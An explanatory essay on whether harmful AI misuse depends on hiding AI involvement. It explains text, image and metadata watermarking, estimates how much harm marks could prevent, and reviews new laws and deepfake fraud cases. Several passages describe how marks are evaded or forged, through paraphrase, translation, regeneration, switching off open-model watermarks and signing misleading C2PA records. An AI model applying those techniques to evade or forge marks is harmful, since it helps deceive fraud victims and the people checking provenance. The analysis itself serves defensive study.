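# Which AI misuse depends on hiding that AI was used, and which does not

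## The claim that most AI misuse requires concealment

People have used AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to cheat on coursework, defraud strangers, spread propaganda, harass people and break into computers. One proposed defense is a provenance signal, which is any mark or record showing that AI made or altered something. It may be a visible label, a signed record attached to a file, or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can find). Such a signal stops a misuse only if the misuser needed to hide that AI was used.

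In November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Aaronson suggested that most nefarious uses of the company's text model GPT require somehow concealing GPT's involvement. Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was spending a year at OpenAI, where his main project was a tool for watermarking GPT's output. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given to a student club, he listed three things the tool might make harder: academic plagiarism, mass propaganda (such as filling every blog with on-topic comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine), and copying someone's writing style in order to incriminate them. He limited his claim about concealment to the uses "that I was able to think of" and concluded that watermarking "would simultaneously attack most misuses."

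Aaronson's hedge matters because he was five months into a new field, was reporting what had come to mind, and offered no count of real cases. "Most" also refers to the kinds of misuse on his own list, which doesn't measure how much damage each kind does.

In April 2023 Aaronson told Daniel Filan, host of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, that the idea came partly from trolls on his own blog, who had been convincingly impersonating various people. He realized that GPT would make this much easier. He named impersonation, propaganda, personalized spam and term papers, and said without qualification that they "all depend on somehow concealing GPT's involvement". That is a fair description of those four, but elsewhere in the conversation he mentioned that one would also want to stop GPT from giving out bomb-making advice and helping people look for security holes in code. Bomb-making instructions work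 whether or not anyone knows that GPT wrote them. So Aaronson knew of counterexamples, and his claim is best read as being about one large family of misuse, in which somebody passes off a machine's text as a person's.

### Why a shared weak point would be worth so much

The case for the claim is about saving effort. Without a shared weakness, each kind of misuse needs its own defense. Universities redesign exams, platforms look for fake accounts, banks delay suspicious payments, and little of what one learns helps the others. If all misuse depends on hiding that AI was used, a single mark added to AI output at one point would work against all of it. The AI company would not have to guess what users intend, as it must when it filters requests. The mark would also work against frauds nobody had foreseen, provided they relied on people mistaking machine text for human text. Such a defense could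 fail quite often and still be more useful than several good defenses that each cover one case.

Readers would also not notice Aaronson's watermark, because his method changes only the source of the randomness a model uses to pick among plausible next words. The hope that watermarking could address many problems at once has since become common in the research literature. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, lists misinformation, scams and academic dishonesty among the problems it could address.

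This assumes that most misusers get their text from companies that watermark it. In his lecture's question period, Aaronson said he hoped watermarking would become an industry standard that any responsible company would adopt. He also said that some safety measures make sense only while a few companies stay years ahead of everyone else. That condition was already failing for images, where people were using Stable Diffusion, an open-source model, to make pictures that OpenAI's image model refused to produce.

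### The student essay

The student essay fits the claim as well as any misuse does. A term paper is useful to the student only as evidence of what the student can do, so it becomes worthless once people learn that a chatbot wrote it. Advertising copy still sells the product after the same discovery. Teachers are also unusually well placed to use a signal that a text is AI-generated, because they expect the paper, receive all of it, and have days or weeks before the grade is final. The length of a term paper helps too, since Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens, which are words or pieces of words, seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

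Even in coursework, using AI is not always cheating. Bassett (2026), in *Does 'AI-watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?*, cites a British survey from the same year in which 94% of undergraduates used AI in their assessments. When nearly all students use AI, teachers need to know how they used it, and a watermark is poor evidence of that. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which describes the mark the company is adding to text from its Claude models, acknowledges that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, argues that in academic publishing even perfect detection might correlate poorly with how much a human contributed intellectually. Strictly speaking, a cheating student has to hide that the model did the thinking, and the use of AI is a clue to that.

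The student can also remove the mark. Aaronson admitted to Filan that he had no defense against someone who asks GPT for a term paper in French and runs the answer through Google Translate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that few students will bother. Anyone can already run an essay through Pangram, a detector that does not depend on watermarks, and keep revising until it passes as human, but by his account almost nobody does, and people just get caught. Students who do remove a watermark also show that they knew they were cheating. This is one observer's impression, but it sounds right for students, many of whom cheat to save effort. It is much less reassuring about professional fraudsters, who can work out the extra step once and then use it on every victim.

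### Hiding the AI, the person or the purpose

Misusers hide several different things, and the claim concerns only one of them.

Concealment of AI use means hiding from the victim or audience that AI produced what they see, hear or read. For example, a wedding guest conceals AI use by having a chatbot write a toast and then accepting compliments on it. The audience knows who is speaking and why, and is mistaken only about who wrote the toast.

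Concealment of identity means hiding who is acting. A restaurant owner who praises the restaurant online under an invented name does this with or without AI. If the owner uses a chatbot and the website labels the review as AI-written, readers still do not learn that the owner posted it. The label may make them suspicious, but a real customer could also have asked a chatbot to tidy up a review.

The trolls on Aaronson's blog were hiding their identity, and if they typed their own comments, no watermark could have exposed them. Hiding who you are is easy to confuse with hiding that you used AI, because AI use is sometimes a clue to a false identity. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) includes impersonation without consent among the problems that watermarking might address. For example, if a message supposedly from your sister carries a watermark, and your sister never uses chatbots,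 you would have a reason to call her. The clue depends on your being right that she never uses them, and it gets weaker as more people let a model write their messages.

Concealment of purpose means hiding what the work is for, above all from the company that supplies the AI model. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for attack code and falsely claim that it is for a security class. The company already knows that AI is involved because it is running the model, so it would learn nothing from a provenance signal.

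A single scam can involve all of this at once, and nearly every wrongdoer hides something. This is partly why the general claim that misuse requires concealment sounds so plausible.

### Two tests

Under the disclosure test, a misuse depends on concealment if the harm would not occur were everyone concerned to know about the AI. A misuser's silence is not enough to show this, since many people never mention the AI because it makes no difference. The test is a thought experiment in which everyone learns about the AI without effort or doubt, before anyone acts on the content. The student's essay would lose its value under those conditions, but the bomb instructions would still be useful. Many cases will fall in between, so the answer is better given as the share of the harm that would remain than as a yes or no.

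The interruption test is whether a provenance signal would reach someone who could still prevent the harm. For that to happen, the content has to carry a mark, the mark has to survive, and someone with access to a detector has to think to run it while there is still time to act on the result.

Watermarking can fail to stop a misuse that depends entirely on concealment. Aaronson gives the example of copying someone's writing style. Suppose someone has a model write a vicious email in the style of a colleague who is known never to use AI, and forwards it to their employer. If the employer knew that a model had written the email, the accusation would fail. But the forger may have destroyed the watermark by running the text through a second model, or the employer may have no access to the detector, or may fire the colleague that afternoon without considering whether AI was used. In each case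 the colleague loses the job, even though a watermark could in principle have exposed the forgery.

Access to detectors has been a real obstacle. Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, complain that a number of recent watermarking proposals fail to describe who may check for the mark. The companies have been slow as well. OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's scheme in 2022 and never released it. According to Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a blog post from August 2026, its leaders worried mostly that customers would leave for a competitor that did not watermark. They had some grounds for this: Willison (2024) relates that in an OpenAI survey nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Google did watermark the text of its Gemini models, but by Aaronson's account it restricted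 checking so heavily that his academic colleagues got little out of it. (Mowshowitz, oddly, describes Google's detector as public.)

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a text watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act and promised a detection service "soon". On November 20, Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for the mark. A teacher grading papers that autumn might therefore have had no way to tell that an essay was watermarked. Even the best case for the claim was failing the interruption test for most teachers, though a company can fix this by opening the detector.

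### How much harm a mark could prevent

The two tests combine into a rough estimate:

**share of harm prevented = (share made with marking tools) × (chance the mark survives) × (chance someone checks it in time) × (share of harm that vanishes once people know about the AI)**

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. For instance, the chance of survival applies only to items that had a mark to begin with, and the chance of a timely check applies only to items that still have one. This matters because the factors are likely to be correlated. A scammer careful enough to strip out a watermark is probably careful enough to choose a tool that never adds one. The scammers who use marking tools will then be the careless ones, and their marks will survive more often than one would expect from an average over all scammers. The shares should also count harm rather than incidents, since one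 large fraud can do more harm than thousands of failed ones.

In the first of two examples with invented numbers, callers clone a grandson's voice and beg for bail money. Tools that add a mark account for 60% of the harm, the mark survives the phone line 70% of the time, someone checks it before the money moves 10% of the time, and 90% of the harm is prevented when the grandparent learns that the voice is synthetic. Marking therefore prevents 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4%, of the total harm.

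In the second case, someone makes a degrading picture of a classmate and passes it around. This time, the tool always adds a label, the label always stays on the picture, and everyone who sees the picture sees the label. The humiliation hardly depends on anyone mistaking the picture for a photograph, so assume the label prevents only 5% of the harm. The product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.05, or 5%.

The two results are nearly the same but call for opposite responses. If phone companies checked calls automatically and raised the chance of a timely check from 10% to 80%, a mark would prevent about 30% of the harm from the voice scam. Engineers can't make a similar improvement for the picture, because everything they could improve is already perfect. The last factor, which the disclosure test estimates, limits the share of harm a mark can prevent to 90% for the scam and 5% for the picture. Even where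 that limit is high, a mark may prevent much less, because the factors are multiplied together, and four factors of 80% each give only 41%. Even if Aaronson is right that every misuse on his list depends on hiding the AI, watermarking could still leave most of the harm in place.

The product leaves out how people respond to the marks. Some students will write their own essays because they fear being checked, even if no one checks, and a count of intercepted essays misses them. Other misusers will switch to tools that don't mark their output. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, relay the standard worry about people who run models themselves and providers who opt out. Each person who switches lowers the first factor, so an estimate from the month after a company starts watermarking would probably be too high a year later.

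## How provenance signals work and where they are lost

The kind of mark determines whether it survives and whether anyone can check it in time. Text is the hardest medium to mark because readers see every word, whereas software can slightly change all of a photograph's millions of pixels without anyone noticing. Aaronson therefore hides the mark in a language model's random choices among likely words.

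### Choosing words with secret numbers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the company's server draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson told Filan that GPT gives "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the". At many other points, several words are about equally likely, and a watermark can go there.

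Aaronson replaces the random draw with a calculation that looks random to everyone except the company:

1. A cryptographic function combines a secret key, the last few tokens and one candidate for the next token, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The same inputs always give the same r, but nobody without the key can tell these numbers from random ones.
2. The server computes an r for each candidate and raises it to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that candidate.
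3. The server outputs the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.8 and "large" a probability of 0.2, and the function returns 0.6 for "big" and 0.9 for "large". Then "big" scores 0.6^1.25, or about 0.53, and "large" scores 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the server writes "large". If the function had returned 0.85 for "large", the server would have written "big", because an unlikely token needs a value very close to 1 to be chosen.

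The exponent 1/p makes each token come up exactly as often as it would have without the watermark. Picking the token with the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniformly random between 0 and 1, then −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p per minute. The rule therefore picks the token whose event happens first. When the events are independent, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the model's probabilities, which add up to 1, so a token with probability p is picked with probability p.

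Readers don't seem to notice the difference between watermarked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that Meta built on Aaronson's. Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers, each with one watermarked and one unmarked answer. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and had no clear preference in the rest.

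However, the guarantee covers single tokens, not whole answers. Under Aaronson's basic rule, the same inputs always give the same r, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer twice. TextSeal fixes this by switching at random between two secret keys, though this makes the mark a little harder to detect.

### How much text a detector needs

To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the r of each token from the text itself. They need neither the prompt nor the model. They then add up a score:

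**score = sum over all tokens of ln(1/(1 − r))**

A token with an r of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the score, and one with an r of 0.99 adds about 4.6. In unmarked text the r values are random numbers, and each token adds 1 on average, with a variance of 1, so a human text of 100 tokens will score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10.

Marked text scores higher because the rule favors tokens with a high r. With two equally likely candidates, the rule picks the one with the larger r, so the token's score is the larger of two random scores that each average 1, and that larger score averages 1.5. A marked text of 100 tokens would then score about 150, which is 5 standard deviations above the average for human text. After 20 tokens, the gap is only 10 points, or about 2.2 standard deviations.

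When one token has nearly all the probability, the rule almost always selects it. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%. The likely token adds about 1.006 to the score when it wins, hardly more than in unmarked text. The unlikely one adds about 5.19, but it wins only once in a hundred steps, so the average is about 1.048. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) gives the exact distribution of the winning r for any set of probabilities, which can be used to calculate other cases.

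| Choice at each step | Average score per token | Standard deviations above unmarked text after 20 tokens | Tokens needed for 5 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four equally likely tokens | 2.083 | 4.8 | about 21 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1.5 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.255 | 1.1 | about 380 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.048 | 0.2 | about 10,700 |

A human text of 100 tokens would score five standard deviations above average by chance about once in 170,000 tries. A bell curve would put the chance at about once in 3.5 million, but the scores of unmarked text follow a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The table lists average scores for marked text, so a detector that used the average as its threshold would miss about half of the marked texts of that length.

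Watermark detection works poorly on short messages. Suppose a messaging company scans a million messages of 20 tokens each, 10,000 of them watermarked, and flags every message that scores above 30. Even if every word was a choice between two equally likely tokens, the company would catch about 5,000 watermarked messages and wrongly flag nearly 22,000 unmarked ones. A stricter threshold would avoid the false flags but miss nearly all of the watermarked messages.

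The company could do much better by pooling messages from the same account. Since the score is a sum, half a dozen short messages are about as informative as one message of 100 tokens, if the same model wrote them all. The recipient of a single text message has nothing to pool. Susser and colleagues propose pooling across a whole platform, using watermarks to estimate how much of its content is synthetic, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients.

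Computer code is also hard to watermark, because syntax and earlier lines often determine the next token. Susser and colleagues note that the same system will typically leave a weaker watermark on code than on stories. If every choice in a program were as lopsided as 99% to 1%, a detector would need roughly a thousand lines to reach 5 standard deviations. Comments and variable names in real programs leave the model more freedom, but they are also the easiest parts to rewrite. Aaronson proved a more general result, that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the text's average entropy, a measure of how open the model's choices are. Halving the entropy can therefore quadruple the amount of text needed.

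Tests on real models give similar results. Sander and colleagues had a model answer questions in five languages, with answers averaging about 150 tokens. With the false alarm rate set to one in a thousand, their detector caught 63.3% of the marked answers. That rate would be useful to a platform looking for patterns, but a teacher or fraud investigator with one short text will often get an inconclusive result.

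Light editing weakens the mark without destroying it. In Aaronson's prototype, each r depended on five tokens in a row, so replacing one token spoils at most five r values, and replacing every tenth token spoils about half of them. In the case with two equally likely tokens, the average score then falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the detector needs 400 tokens instead of 100. A full paraphrase or translation spoils nearly all the r values.

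Mixing marked text into a longer human-written document also dilutes the signal. When Sander and colleagues hid one marked passage of 400 tokens in Wikipedia text, a test of the whole document stopped working once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. A method that searches for marked stretches still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens, but it failed when they cut the passage into five pieces and scattered them through a document of 8,000 tokens.

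### Marks on pictures and sound, and signed metadata

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks. The text version, used in Gemini, also works by steering the choice of tokens. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version, which instead uses two neural networks. One makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and the other looks for those changes later. Because the first network needs only the finished picture, Google can use it with any image generator. By October 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Audio watermarks work in much the same way, with changes too faint to hear.

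A single picture can carry far more evidence than a short text. Pixel Seal, a similar watermark from Meta, hides 256 bits in each image. On an unmarked image, the decoder would match about 128 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. If detection requires 192 matching bits, an unmarked image would have to score 8 standard deviations above the average to trigger it. The difficulty with pictures is therefore usually getting someone to run the decoder, not the lack of data that ruins detection in short texts.

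Signed metadata is another way to record where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include AI companies, news organizations and platforms. Software that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file, stating, for example, that an AI model created it. The record usually includes a hash, which is a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes. Anyone can read the record and check the signature with free software, without the secret keys that make watermarks hard for outsiders to read.

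The signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. It is also easy to lose, since saving the picture in another format breaks the hash, and a screenshot doesn't include the record. Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should break when someone alters the file, whereas an AI watermark should survive.

Nobody needs software to read a visible label. It may be part of the picture itself, such as a logo in the corner, or a notice that a platform displays beside a post. A logo disappears when someone crops the picture. A platform's notice is harder for the poster to remove, but the platform has to learn that the content is synthetic before it can display one, and it usually learns this from the metadata. So the most readable signal often depends on the most fragile one. (Whether viewers change their minds when they see a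 label is another matter.)

### One picture on its way to a viewer

Suppose someone uses Google's image generator to make a photograph of a bridge collapse that never happened, and posts it to Instagram. Google gives the picture both a SynthID watermark and a C2PA record. This is close to the best case, since many generators add neither. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used labels like C2PA's. The share of pictures with a mark is probably higher than the share of generators that add one, because some of the most popular generators do, but a forger can choose any generator.

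The forger could also have run an open-weight model on their own computer. Stable Diffusion XL, for example, comes with a watermarking step that the user can switch off. Nemecek and colleagues switched it off because it would have interfered with their experiment. Users could also switch off Aaronson's scheme, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks the next token. Aaronson told Filan that he would like to see a watermark hidden in the model's parameters, where nobody could remove it without retraining the model, but he left this as an open problem.

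Next, the forger may crop the picture or take a screenshot of it. This removes or invalidates the C2PA record, but the watermark probably survives. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on 500 images marked with Pixel Seal. They compressed the images, cropped them by 10%, or shrank and enlarged them to imitate a screenshot. Their software still detected the watermark every time.

Ordinary users do those things to pictures, but a determined forger can have another AI model redraw the image, which removes many kinds of invisible watermark and leaves the picture looking much the same. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

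Instagram may well show no label even if the forger leaves the picture unaltered and its C2PA record arrives intact. The newest audit of platforms is Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026. Indicator, a publication about online deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105.

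*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, the standards body for news-media metadata, traces most of these misses to companies using different formats. OpenAI and Google write C2PA records, but in different versions. Meta writes a simpler, unsigned note into the file. LinkedIn reads C2PA and ignores Meta's note, so it recognized everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest reads Meta's note and OpenAI's records but can't handle Google's. As a result, both platforms had recognition rates near two thirds. Instagram seems to read only the kind of note Meta writes, so it would have missed the record on the picture of the bridge.

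In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the five platforms labeled only 169 of 516 posts, and every platform except Instagram had improved by March. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, says the platforms have the talent to fix the rest and lack only the will. He seems to be right about the files in this audit, since reading a second format is routine engineering. But Indicator used tools from large companies and had no reason to strip the metadata, since it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Its figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of misuse that platforms label.

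If a picture has no label, a suspicious viewer has to find a detector. Each company's detector generally recognizes only that company's own marks, so the viewer has to guess which generator made the picture or try one detector after another. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that Meta and TikTok introduced their detectors only within the past few months.

In August 2026, Indicator published *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a review, done with the human rights group WITNESS, of thirteen companies that make image, video or audio generators. Seven seemed to have no public detector. Of the rest, only one company's detector recognized all the test images made by its own generator.

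The watermark in the picture of the bridge could be intact and readable by Google, while people who see the picture on Instagram learn nothing. Gowal and colleagues expect this to change as decoders start checking most of what people share on the web. An automatic check of every upload would help far more than a public detector, because nobody would have to be suspicious first.

### False and contradictory marks

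Provenance marks can mislead as well as get lost. Nemecek and colleagues took watermarked AI-generated images and signed them with a C2PA record that listed them as edited by a person in a photo editor. The record left out the field for AI generation, which the standard allows. The signature and the watermark were both valid, but the record contradicted the watermark. A platform that checks only C2PA would have found a valid signature and no indication of AI.

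The researchers did this without breaking any cryptography. They signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so a platform that accepts only certificates from recognized issuers would be harder to fool. A simple remedy is to check the record and the watermark together. The researchers classified all 3,500 test images correctly this way, but they know of no platform that runs this combined check.

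Someone can also make a watermark appear on text that the AI didn't produce. Say a chatbot writes 300 words about a vaccine, including that it is "now recommended" during pregnancy, and a troll changes "now" to "not". The watermark is designed to survive small edits, so nearly all of it remains, and the troll can use it as false proof that the chatbot gave dangerous advice. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that most schemes guard only against accidental false alarms, on text by people who have never seen marked text. Forgers can collect and study marked text, and they can submit drafts to the detector until one registers as watermarked.

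This conflicts with the interruption test, which favors giving the detector to as many people as possible. Aaronson recognized in 2023 that publishing OpenAI's key would let anyone check a text. But it would also let a cheater keep changing an essay until the detector no longer flagged it, and let an enemy of the company put its watermark on anything. He wanted a scheme with one key for adding the mark and another for checking it, but he didn't know how to build one.

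Cryptographers have since found ways to do this. The scheme of Lin and colleagues lets anyone check a text, accepts only texts that closely resemble something the model wrote, and can recover the original passage. In the vaccine example, a reader could see that the chatbot had written "now". The scheme's guarantees cover replaced characters but not insertions, deletions or paraphrase, and it is a theoretical construction, not a product.

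### Marking duties in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission, companies that provide generative AI must mark the audio, images, video and text it produces in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. Those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

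In July, the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems already on the market before August got until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission. That period has just ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems, but all the audits described above predate the deadline. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

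The law does not require a particular mark. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards and expects companies to combine several, such as metadata and watermarks. About 190 organizations had signed a voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Indicator counts 82 that signed the part committing providers to build a detector.

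The duty on providers to mark AI output is much more useful for preventing misuse than the duty on users to label it. A scammer won't label a deepfake just because Article 50 requires it, but may well use a commercial generator that marks the file automatically.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, August 2. According to Indicator, it applies to providers with at least a million users and requires them to offer a public detector. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not apply to essays or written scams.

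China's rules are older and go further. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labeling measures that took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must visibly label content that could mislead the public, and they must add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it.

That last duty addresses the step where the bridge picture's provenance signal was lost. Article 50 applies to those who provide or use AI systems, so it does not cover a platform that only hosts someone else's picture. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show provenance data.

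## Impersonating a known person: the false Rubio messages and the Arup video call

In mid-June 2025, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and texted one an invitation to talk on Signal.

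The State Department warned all its embassies and consulates about the impostor in a cable dated July 3. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the department thought the impostor was probably trying to trick people into giving up information or access to their accounts. The cable did not name the recipients, and nobody has said publicly whether any of them replied. Lee (2025), in *AI tech used to impersonate Rubio*, quoted an anonymous official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated." The authorities did not know who was responsible, according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*.

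The case is therefore good evidence of what impostors try, but it provides little evidence of how well it works. Similar attempts came before and after it. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that people had received calls from someone who sounded like Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to Lee, the caller seemed to have Wiles's phone contacts but was not using her number. In December the FBI warned again that impostors were still posing as senior officials.

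The fraud against Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, did succeed. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first. Then he joined a video call, saw what looked like the CFO and other colleagues, and put his doubts aside. The South China Morning Post reported that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, for a total of HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters, according to Business Insider India. All the transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on January 29.

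In *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator from June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said the police believed the scammers had made a recording for the call in advance, using public video and audio of the CFO. The employee never interacted with anyone on the call. The scammers ended it with an excuse and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message. One question to the CFO would probably have exposed them. A police superintendent told The Standard, in *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, that scammers often claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, so that victims don't ask for clarification.

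### Larger frauds since Arup

In September 2026, Reuters reported that scammers had taken tens of millions of euros from Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Its chairman thought he was dealing with a lawyer, according to Fadilpašić's *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that he believed the request was genuine and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* puts the loss at €95 million.

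The largest American case also involves lawyers. In the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men on November 5, 2026. Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million. The men are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the charges.

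*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method from the indictment. The group allegedly picked accounting employees who could approve large payments. The employee got an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, with a nondisclosure agreement attached. The group then made a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive referred the employee to a lawyer, played by a member of the group using the name of a real attorney at a real firm. The false lawyer eventually told the employee where to send the money.

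### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 complaints about online crime as "AI related", with losses of $893 million. The FBI applies this label to any complaint that mentions AI. The total could therefore include a complaint from a person who lost money to a fake "AI trading" program, but would leave out one from a clerk who never realized that the boss's voice was cloned.

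| Kind of fraud, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes in the report | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Frauds like the one against Arup fall under business email compromise, which includes phone and video calls despite its name. The FBI's closest figure for voice cloning covers "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025.

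These numbers are probably too low. Arup alone lost $25.6 million in about a week, nearly as much as the losses from all AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in a year. The FBI argues that many victims of investment scams don't realize how much AI was involved, because total losses from these scams are so much larger than the losses reported as AI-related. But the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The label is also new, so the data don't yet show a trend.

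Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*, cites a count by the security company Surfshark, which put cumulative losses from deepfake fraud at $897 million by mid-2025. This total is close to the FBI's figure only by coincidence. Surfshark counted deepfakes over several years, and $401 million of its total came from scams in which fake public figures promoted investments.

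A few large cases can dominate such totals. The Hong Kong police had recorded three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024, and the Arup case accounted for about 98% of the money.

### Is the lie about AI or about identity?

These cases fit Aaronson's claim better than almost any others, because nearly all of the harm disappears under the disclosure test. If the Arup employee had known that AI generated the CFO's face and voice, he would surely not have sent the money. A foreign minister who knew that the Rubio voicemail was synthetic would at least have called the State Department before replying.

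The impostor needs people to believe that the message is from Rubio. The belief that no AI was involved matters only because it supports that one. A skilled human mimic could leave the same voicemail, and no watermark would expose it. Rubio could also have his staff send invitations using an authorized clone of his voice, which might deceive nobody about anything important.

In one criminal case, an impostor allegedly posed as the same employee first without AI and then with it. The Department of Justice alleges that senior staff at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company kept a departed employee on the payroll from 2020 to 2025 and collected the salary themselves. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the staff recruited someone to impersonate the employee. Human resources then asked for a video call, and the impostor used an AI program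 to look like the employee. Even a perfect AI detector would have caught the impostor only on the video call, because the earlier interview didn't involve AI.

The false lawyers in the New York case are another example. An employee who has never heard a lawyer's voice can't tell whether it is the right one, so the impostor doesn't need to clone it. However, Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the group used AI to imitate attorneys as well as executives. Brinsa relates that one defendant had a handwritten script for these calls. If an employee asked whether anyone else at the company knew about the deal, he was to answer "not yet". Whoever wrote the script was worried that the employee would talk to a colleague.

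Knowing that a voice is synthetic exposes an impostor only if honest people rarely use synthetic voices. Suppose that one in 1,000 voice messages claiming to come from a boss is fraudulent, that 90% of the fraudulent ones are synthetic, and that a detector identifies synthetic voices without error. If only one in 10,000 genuine messages is synthetic, a flagged message has a 90% chance of being fraudulent. If bosses start sending a tenth of their genuine messages through an authorized voice clone, that chance falls below 1%. These numbers are invented, but the effect is so large that the exact values hardly matter. To distinguish the real boss's clone from a scammer's, the employee would need to know who sent the message.

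A weaker version of Aaronson's claim is defensible. Good mimics are scarce, but commercial services can clone a voice from 15 to 30 seconds of speech, according to Goldman. If marks made cloned voices useless to criminals, voice impersonation might become rare again, even though the lie is about who is speaking. That would remove the uplift, meaning the things criminals can do only with AI.

I expect that would help with calls like those in the New York case. It would help less with fraud as a whole, because criminals who can no longer use a clone can send an email instead of hiring a mimic. Most of the $3 billion that businesses reported losing in 2025 came from complaints that don't mention AI. The State Department's cable also described a separate Russia-linked campaign from April 2025, in which someone posing as a fictitious department official tried to get into the Gmail accounts of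 scholars, dissidents and journalists. CBS News' account of that campaign doesn't mention AI.

### Whether a mark would arrive in time

The interruption test is much harder to pass. Nobody has published which tools the Rubio impostor or the New York defendants used, so outsiders can't tell whether those voices carried a mark. The EU now requires commercial voice generators to mark their output, but this rule did not yet apply when these frauds began, and a criminal can still run an open-weight model that adds no mark.

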